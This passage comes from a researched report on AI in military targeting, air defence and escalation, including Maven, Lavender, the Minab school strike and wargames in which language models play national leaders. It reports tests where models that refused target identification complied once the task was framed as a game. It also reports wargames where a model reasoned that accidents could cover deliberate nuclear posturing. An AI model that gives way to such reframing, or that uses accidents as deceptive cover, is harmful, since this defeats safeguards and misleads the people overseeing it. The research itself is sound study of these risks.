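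Designers can also require reasons, either from the machine or from the officer. Explanations from the machine can backfire, because a plausible explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive. In tests, biased diagnostic software made doctors less accurate, and even when the software explained its answers, they were about nine percentage points less accurate than without help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the best designs make people verify the output for themselves. An officer at the air base might have to name one piece of evidence for the "hostile" label that the computer had not used. If he couldn't find any, he would at least know that he was relying on the computer alone. But finding and entering the evidence might take 15 seconds, and he has only 10 for each track.

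Crews can rehearse failures too. Suppose one recommendation in 500 is wrong and a crew sees 50 a month. On average, the crew will meet one mistake every ten months, and after a long run of correct recommendations it may stop checking for them. In an exercise, trainers could plant a mistake in every tenth recommendation so that the crew learns what a false missile track or a misaligned radar looks like. But if every exercise contains mistakes, the crew may start rejecting good recommendations in war, so some exercises should contain none. In their study of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users. These might include requalification, which would be especially useful after a software upgrade because the system may then fail in different ways from those the crew has rehearsed.

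Delaying the decision to fire gives the supervisor more time, but some targets arrive too quickly to allow it. The base could require a 60-second check before firing at a lone aircraft four minutes away and no delay for a missile in its final dive. The rule would need to use measured speed and height instead of the system's label, because an aircraft mislabelled as a missile, as the Tornado was, would otherwise skip the check.

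Finally, the machine can be designed not to recommend an option. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next Tomahawk prototype would work out which missiles could reach the target but would not rank them. This keeps the tedious search automatic and leaves the choice to the controller. It would also be slower, because the ranking had saved the students time, and a controller with 128 missiles in the air might need that time. For the air base, a compromise would be to have the officer classify a doubtful track before seeing the computer's label. A disagreement would be a good reason to send the drone.

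### Humans misidentify targets too

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that human judgement is a poor standard of safety. The crew of the Vincennes made their mistake despite having correct radar data. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a similar mistake in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

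Several sources agreed and were still wrong, perhaps because the radio intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat, where he thinks they lack the necessary judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His account is better evidence for giving commanders software to check their judgement than for deciding whether a human or a machine should make the final decision.

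Adding a human supervisor can make the result worse, even if the supervisor catches most of the system's mistakes. Suppose a system recommends firing at 100 aircraft, of which 10 are harmless and the rest are attackers. A supervisor who vetoes 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones saves 8 harmless aircraft and blocks shots at 9 attackers. If a better system makes one mistake in 100 recommendations, the same supervisor saves 0.8 harmless aircraft on average and blocks shots at 9.9 attackers. Someone who considers shooting down a harmless aircraft five times as bad as failing to fire at an attacker would keep the supervisor in the first case and remove him in the second.

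The supervisor's error rates may also change as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A veto rate measured with an unreliable prototype could therefore overstate how many mistakes a crew will catch once the software is better.

A fair test would give the same simulated attacks to crews working without recommendations, to the machine alone, and to crews supervising the machine. The crews would be active-duty personnel with realistic workloads, and the attacks would include decoys, broken transponders and faults that neither the crews nor the programmers had seen before. The researchers would know the identity of every aircraft, so they could count shots at harmless aircraft separately from missed attackers. They would also need to vary the number of tracks, since crews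 who can supervise the machine well with two tracks may fail with twenty.

None of the experiments above made this comparison, partly because it would take many simulated missions. Suppose one arrangement fires at 4% of harmless aircraft and another at 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test, researchers would need about 1,140 encounters with harmless aircraft under each arrangement. With ten such aircraft in each mission, that is 114 missions per arrangement, while the Navy's test of its display had 16.

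## What changes when AI helps choose targets on land?

Air defences react to something already on its way, whereas on land, armed forces mostly use AI to look for things to attack. Much as in air defence, the software combines reports, labels an object, ranks it and matches it with a weapon. But a rocket launcher parked in a barn has no speed or course for a radar to measure, so its label has to come from photographs, intercepted signals and databases, many of which record what somebody saw months or years ago.

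Civilians also live and work around the targets. From above, a warehouse full of rockets can look the same as one full of rice, and a barracks can become a clinic without any change to its roof. Software can also misidentify people. In comments published with its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that machine learning may put some civilians at greater risk, including those who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers.

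The attacker often has more time than an air defence crew. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, so planners can send a drone for another look or ask somebody who knows the town. Any hurry to strike it mostly comes from the attacker's own plan. Mobile launchers are an exception, because they may drive off within minutes.

### When the list outgrows the checks

Suppose ten analysts can each check four proposed targets a day, spending two hours on each. If staff propose 30 targets a day by hand, the analysts can keep up. If software proposes 200, 160 go unchecked each day, and the backlog reaches 1,120 after a week. The commander can attack only the checked targets, find 40 more analysts, or cut each check to 24 minutes. Shortening the checks is the easiest option, and it can happen without anyone announcing it.

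Outdated entries cause a different problem. Suppose a database lists 10,000 military sites, 1% of them become civilian each year, and nobody updates the labels. After seven years, about 680 labels are wrong. A force that attacked 1,000 of these sites at random would hit about 68 civilian ones. Better image recognition wouldn't help if the software took its labels from the database.

The ICRC is also concerned about software that merges several steps, such as identification, ranking and the choice of weapon, into one output. People used to take part in each step, so an imagery specialist might catch what an intelligence analyst had missed. With merged steps, the officer at the end may have no real decision left except whether to trust the software. The ICRC adds that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

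### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video because analysts could not watch it all. The American software company Palantir built the project's successor, the Maven Smart System. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, the system combines more than 150 data inputs to inform decisions from targeting to command and control. Users see detections and intelligence reports on a map, and can nominate an object as a target and match it with a weapon.

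US officials stress that people make the targeting decisions. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She said a person checked the AI's output at every step. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets".

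Anonymous officials told Bloomberg's investigators that Maven now dominates the targeting process, from the first intelligence inputs to the later reviews, and cuts some work from hours to minutes. This is a larger role than the official statements describe, but both accounts can be true, because a person can approve every strike while software shapes nearly everything that person sees.

The speed of AI targeting is better documented than its accuracy. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an Army headquarters using Maven could do the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Press reports that year said people in the same unit recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then. There is much less public evidence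 on how often it correctly identifies a building's current use, which is a harder task.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system helps intelligence staff find buildings and other structures to attack. The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel and says that the system helps produce targets quickly and that a human analyst makes the final selection. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, praised the increase in speed in 2023, saying that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas its machine had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. At that rate, analysts would have many more targets to check.

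Lavender concerns people, and the public account of it comes mostly from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call in 2024. They said Lavender used surveillance data to score Gaza residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak marked 37,000 people. According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. The military then let officers treat the list much like a human decision. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

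If the 90% accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. One person would need about 206 hours to check every name for 20 seconds, or 18,500 hours to spend half an hour on each. The 20-second check could catch a woman on the list, but would rarely catch a man wrongly labeled a militant. The 37,000 figure counts potential targets, not people attacked.

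The military denies the central claim. In 2024 it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. But in a recorded talk in 2023, a data scientist from Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known Hamas members. He, too, said that people made the decisions. The talk makes the denial harder to accept as worded, but it doesn't show what officers did in the war. The evidence for that is still mainly the six officers' testimony.

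Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the American, Israeli and Ukrainian cases and caution that outsiders can rarely establish exactly which technology these systems use or what part it played in a particular attack.

### Ukraine's maps and drones

Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared map. Units use it to see where the enemy is and to coordinate attacks. Another program, Avengers, searches drone video for military vehicles, and the defence ministry has said it finds about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. That figure counts detections, so it may include the same tank several times, and it doesn't show how many were wrong. Palantir also supplies Ukraine with software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the country's targeting, but he was describing his own product, and other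 Ukrainian systems do similar work.

Some Ukrainian attack drones have software that steers them through the last few hundred metres of flight, where jamming often breaks the radio link. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the drone follows it without further commands. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot still chooses the target, but once the link is lost, he can't call the drone back if a civilian car drives into view.

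| System | Main inputs | Output | Who approves, according to its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Satellite and drone images, intelligence reports, databases | Detections, possible targets, matches with weapons | Commanders, after staff review |
| Gospel | Intelligence on places | Buildings and structures to consider attacking | An analyst, then commanders |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on people | A ranked list of suspected militants, according to the officers; a cross-reference database, according to the military | An analyst examines each target independently |
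| Delta and Avengers | Drone video, satellites, sensors, soldiers' reports | A shared map with detected vehicles | Commanders and weapon crews |
| Drones with last-stage guidance | The drone's own video | Steering towards the marked target | The pilot, before the drone takes over |

Ukraine's experience with AI targeting is a poor guide to Gaza or Iran. Many of Ukraine's targets are tanks and guns in areas near the front line that most civilians have left, and a tank is much easier to identify by its shape than a militant or a command post.

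### Battle plans in ten seconds

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments called DASH that compare software with human staff. The task is to turn a problem, such as a new target, into courses of action that specify which aircraft and weapons to use. In a round in Las Vegas in summer 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team built planning tools with military battle managers. The Air Force said the software responded in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it.

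Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave a more cautious account that September. The software had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but he warned that not all of the software's plans were completely viable. The mistakes were reportedly subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and so would take time to find. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write their three.

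The machines did much better in a later round. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that it produced them up to 90% faster than people. The human staff took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans passed. This is the best evidence so far that software can do this kind of planning both faster and better than hurried staff. But it compares the best machine with typical human results, and the Air Force has published little about the test problems or the scoring. A tactically valid plan can also still send a bomb to the wrong building, because the planner starts from a target that somebody else has identified.

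### What language models add

Large language models can read reports that older targeting software could only store. A planner can ask for a one-page summary of everything known about a site, or for three ways to attack it and a draft order. The model can also work as an agent, a program that breaks a task into steps and uses other software to carry them out. It might search a database, request a drone picture, run a weapons calculator and combine the results.

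These models sometimes invent facts, and they state them as fluently as true ones. A summary can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. If 30 reports call a building a headquarters and one notes that it "may now be a clinic", the model may well drop the one report that matters. The summary is meant to save the planner from reading the original reports, but he won't notice the omission unless he reads them.

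The models also tend to accept a user's framing of a request. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes tests in which Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked models from several companies to pick out targets in battlefield images. Vals found that models that refused often complied when the user called the exercise a game.

In one test, Vals used satellite photographs of a primary school in Minab, Iran, which missiles hit in February 2026. The photographs, taken in 2024 and 2025, showed a wall between the school and a military compound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 performed worst, marking the school as a military target in 69% of trials that presented the images as real and 72% of those that presented them as scenes from a game. Vals sometimes asked for exactly three targets, which may have led models to name a third when they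 had identified only two. Even so, a planner would need to check every answer from a model with that record. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's leading models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The test is not evidence about the strike. It used a simplified task, and Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 in September 2026, almost seven months after the missiles hit.

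### A network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to Bloomberg, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described an interoperable network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That same day, Bloomberg revealed the new targeting doctrine, which gives machines a larger role.

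Suppose one AI agent looks up a building, another requests a picture, a third chooses a weapon and a fourth drafts the order. If each is right 98% of the time and they fail independently, all four are right about 92% of the time. The bigger danger is an early mistake that later agents accept. If the first agent returns an outdated label for the building, the others may choose a suitable weapon and draft an order for a target that no longer exists, and their apparent agreement will look like confirmation.

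Stanley's phrase doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or specify what evidence the person must see. Like "in the loop", it could describe an officer who reads the original reports and can order another look, or one who only approves a finished package. The ICRC recommends designs that let users check an output against another source and give them time to think. A network promoted mainly for faster information could provide both, but only if commanders use some of the saved time for checking.

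### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT, an American television station.

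The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that it had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area that was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. US databases still listed the site as military. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

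According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June that the planners' imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the painted playground, which were visible in commercial pictures by 2018. Either the planners' image was older or less detailed than that, or they did not recognise what it showed.

By March a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). The military then opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone from planners to the crews who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The investigation's findings reached Central Command in April, but an official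 told KEYT that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, declined before a House committee to accept responsibility while the inquiry continued. He said the school was "located on an active" Revolutionary Guards missile base (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Callous Disregard' of Hegseth, Top House Dem Does Not 'Trust' Pentagon*, 2026). The walls and separate entrances count against that description. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had still not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, while The Straits Times reported that it had been nearly complete for months and that senior officials meant to hold the report until after the November elections.

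### Did AI contribute?

US forces used AI in the war. In March Cooper said "advanced AI tools" were helping staff sift large amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had checked. The Pentagon would not answer publicly, citing the investigation.

Anonymous officials went further, telling Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven with its old military label and then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the system's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

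Other sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If both accounts are right, some staff waited for a warning from Maven while others dismissed warnings in another part of the process. Better software might help the staff who never got a warning, but it would do little for those who ignored one.

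None of this shows that an AI system decided to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes the same point and describes a human targeting process that used AI and had a critical error in its data. Such errors can kill people even when no AI is involved. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners misidentified the building and their databases failed to show where the embassy was. A more plausible criticism of the AI at Minab is that it helped planners assemble a very long target list quickly and gave some of them false confidence that a person or a system had checked it.

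Other causes may have mattered more. US forces reportedly struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after an urgent order shortened the time for finalising targets. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person working ten eight-hour days would have had less than five minutes for each of 1,000 targets. No specialist from that team reviewed the school, and the rules did not require a review. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially in a war that a country has chosen to start.

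On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reported the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Minab is a strong reason to take the warning seriously because, by Cooper's account, people made the final decision on every target. But the Pentagon's report was still unpublished, so the hearing could not establish how much Maven contributed.

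Whether Maven has made American targeting better or worse is also unclear. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that no evidence supports the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or improved accuracy. But a rise in deaths doesn't show that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes, the kind of war and the rules on civilian harm can also change. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike against similar targets, with and without the software.

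AI could also help find mistakes like this one. Palantir has reportedly changed its software since the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could send anomalies to a person for review. At Minab, that check would have taken almost no effort and might have found the playground. It would be much less useful for detecting that a displaced family had moved into a house the week before, and it would not help if planners under pressure ignored the flag.

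## Could automatic responses start or widen a conflict?

Governments chose to start the war in which the missiles hit Minab, but automatic systems might also start fighting that no government chose. One side's system may switch on a radar or send a drone as a precaution, and software across the border may classify this as the start of an attack. If that software then triggers a precaution in response, the first system has new evidence of danger. This exchange can repeat several times before the two sides' leaders talk.

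### One minute at the border

Suppose the hypothetical air base lies near a border, and a rival country has a missile battery on the other side. During a tense week, both sides have set their systems to respond automatically. A stray weather balloon drifts towards the border.

| Seconds | Automatic response | Effect on the other side's software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The base sends its drone to look at the balloon | The drone's threat value rises from 0.2 to 0.5 |
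| 20 | The battery aims its fire-control radar at the drone | The battery's threat value rises from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 30 | The base jams the radar | The drone's threat value rises to 0.9, because jamming often precedes an attack |
| 45 | The battery fires at the drone | The battery's threat value rises to 0.95 |
| 60 | The base orders a rocket unit to destroy the battery | The rival's headquarters receives a report of an attack on its territory |

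Each automatic response follows a rule that probably seemed sensible to the officer who approved it. But if a duty officer needs three minutes to reach his counterpart by telephone, the rocket unit receives its order two minutes before they start talking.

Whether such an exchange grows or fades depends on how strongly each side answers. If both sides answer every move with one 1.2 times as strong, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the first precaution. If the battery's factor is only 0.7 and the base's is still 1.2, each round trip multiplies the strength by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 and the exchange fades. So one side can stop a spiral alone if it holds back enough. Faster replies don't change these factors, but they leave less time in which somebody might notice the balloon. Ten replies take less than two minutes at ten seconds each and ten hours at an hour each.

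In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. For example, one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

Jamming would be far more dangerous if it disabled a nuclear-armed state's warning network. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that a state trying to counter an adversary's algorithms could blind the adversary and trigger a "dead hand", an automated nuclear launch system like the one the Soviet Union developed.

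### When waiting looks worse

Software can also encourage a deliberate attack by predicting that the chance of success will fall. Suppose a planning system gives a strike on a rival's missile launchers a 0.8 chance of success today but only 0.5 next week, after the launchers have dispersed. The leaders put the cost of a war at 30 points if their strike succeeds and 100 if it fails, and the cost of peace at zero. Striking today has an expected cost of

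0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44

If they wait and war comes anyway, the expected loss is 65. Striking first therefore looks better once they think the chance of war is above 44/65, or about 68%. If the two estimates of success were equal, waiting would never have a higher expected loss than striking.

The estimates can create this pressure even if both are badly calibrated. If the true chances are 0.6 and 0.3, the threshold moves only to about 73%. The decline may also be false. The software might give 0.5 for next week only because it can't predict where the launchers will go, even though reconnaissance would find them again. The true chance would then be 0.8 in both weeks, so there would be no reason to hurry.

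The rival can do the same calculation. If its leaders learn that their launchers look vulnerable until next week, they have a reason to expect an attack and to fire first. This makes war more likely, which strengthens the first side's case for striking today.

A country with nuclear weapons deters attack by being able to retaliate, so it has most to fear from software that finds its launchers. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports this concern among experts convened by RAND, an American research organisation. They thought faster intelligence analysis and more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable, which might lead them to take drastic steps. A country might do so even if the software couldn't find its launchers.

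### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

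Petrov thought a real American attack would involve a barrage of missiles, not five. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellite system and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. He had 10 minutes to decide, according to the website Russia Matters, which says he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time there fine-tuning the Oko software. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013).

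Launching missiles automatically on a satellite warning would have started a nuclear war that night. It is much less certain that Petrov prevented one, because other people would have had to order a launch, and they might also have doubted a five-missile attack or waited for the ground radar. His main argument also depended on how few missiles the false alarm showed. If the same fault had produced 500 apparent launches, he could have relied only on his distrust of the satellites and on radar that could not detect missiles until minutes later.

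### A wargame with automated forces

Real cases are rare, so researchers also use wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve.

A commander who announces that his missiles will fire automatically makes his threat more believable because he gives up some control, but this also makes it harder for him to back down. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. Some governments might therefore choose automatic responses even if they understand the danger.

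RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. In the border example, the battery's crew might switch off their radar to calm things down. An officer could recognise the gesture, but software might only record that the battery had become harder to locate.

The result shows one way escalation could happen but doesn't measure how often it would. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. A game's designers also decide what the machines do and how fast they act, and those choices may largely determine the outcome.

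### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have run simulated crises in which language models play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) used invented nations. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that most of the models in that study escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses shifted when the scenario changed.

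Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

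At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini launched it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats or strikes.

The accidents are the part of the study most relevant to automatic weapons. At least one occurred in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate move. Some models then planned to exploit their own accidents. For example, Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

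GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 900 in those games and 175 in open-ended ones. This fits the idea that deadlines encourage escalation, but Payne acknowledges that their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios they appeared in. The scenario description for the games about rising and declining powers included the words "this opportunity may not come again". Models always produced arguments for having to act before the opportunity passed in these games, but that wording makes this weaker evidence than it seems.

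Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

The number of decisions in each game can explain part of the difference between the two studies' rates of nuclear use. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions for the two players together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 48% of games. The rest of the difference may arise because Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns in games that someone had to win, whereas the benchmark consisted of separate multiple-choice questions.

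The benchmark's consistency results are more troubling for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences may reflect real differences in strategy. They had no human answers for comparison, and the models couldn't ask for more information.

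The language in which a question is asked can change whether an AI model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same fictional conflict in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. However, the experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly. The opponent in the game had no nuclear weapons, and launching won immediately.

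A simulated crisis can show that a deadline, an accident or a change of language affects a model's choices, but it can't give the probability of a real war, because the players face no real consequences and the designers choose the options and rewards. War on the Rocks rejects two sweeping interpretations of Payne's study: that AI will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation, and that it could revolutionise wargaming.

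None of these experiments with language models reproduced the border exchange, in which sensors and weapons respond within seconds. Researchers could come closer by connecting two air defence systems in a simulator, putting human commanders in charge of each, and counting how often a harmless event led to shots. They could then repeat the test with different delays and operating modes.

### The case for automatic defence

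Automation may also make war less likely. Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that AI, if properly implemented, could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 40 of a country's 50 missile launchers. Its leaders would be under great pressure to fire as soon as they received a warning. If an automatic defence could limit the loss to 10 launchers, they could wait to find out whether the warning was real.

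A defence around cities could encourage a country to strike first. If a first strike would leave the rival with 10 missiles, and the attacker's city defences could stop 8 of them, the attacker's leaders might think they could survive a war they started. A defence that protects a country's ability to retaliate could instead discourage a rival from attacking.

In a smaller conflict, stopping an attack gives leaders more choice about how to respond. Israel and its partners reported intercepting 99% of the drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024. Israel's leaders were then under less pressure to retaliate heavily than they would have been if the attack had killed hundreds of people.

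Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software cuts the analysis from 12 minutes to 2, leaders have 28 minutes to decide instead of 18. They lose this benefit if they use the faster analysis only to respond sooner. In many cases, leaders don't need to hurry. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that they may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations.

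### Brakes on escalation

Two rules could have interrupted the border exchange. If the base had allowed automatic fire only at objects attacking people or equipment on its own territory, it would not have ordered the rocket strike by itself. A two-minute delay before either side jammed a radar or aimed one at a drone would have given the drone time to photograph the balloon. Both rules would still let the base shoot at an incoming missile immediately. But the base could lose a drone by following them, and an attacker who knew about the delay could exploit it.

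Individual armed forces can adopt such rules, but no public agreement between rival powers appears to require them. The U.S. Department of Defense treats self-defence as a special case by applying a lighter review to supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles, but this policy does not ban automatic fire elsewhere.

A hotline could let one government tell another that an AI system's action was accidental or still under investigation. Jiang proposed one between the American and Chinese militaries in September 2026. The two militaries already have a crisis line, but Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions its usefulness, according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman says Beijing may take days to agree on a response. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September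 2026, after President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would help in a fast exchange only if somebody with authority answered it and the weapons did not fire before the two sides had spoken.

Jiang also wants explicit bans on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals before the September meeting.

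US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024). According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind. A voluntary declaration promoted by the United States also recommends keeping humans in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*.

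These commitments would rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but they would not stop two conventional systems from starting a war in which leaders consider using nuclear weapons. They also cover little of the information those leaders receive. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) explains that a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through automated processing and data fusion before it reached a human. A president could therefore have sole authority to launch and still act on a false alarm. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) calls for limits on the type and extent of AI in these supporting systems too, and finds no dedicated international framework that sets them.

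## What do law and policy require of the humans in charge?

No treaty deals specifically with automated targeting, but the law of war already covers it. That law binds people and states, not machines, so a person has to make sure that any attack a system recommends or orders is lawful.

### Three duties in an attack

The main text is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but they must still obey the parts that have become customary law, including the core of three duties.

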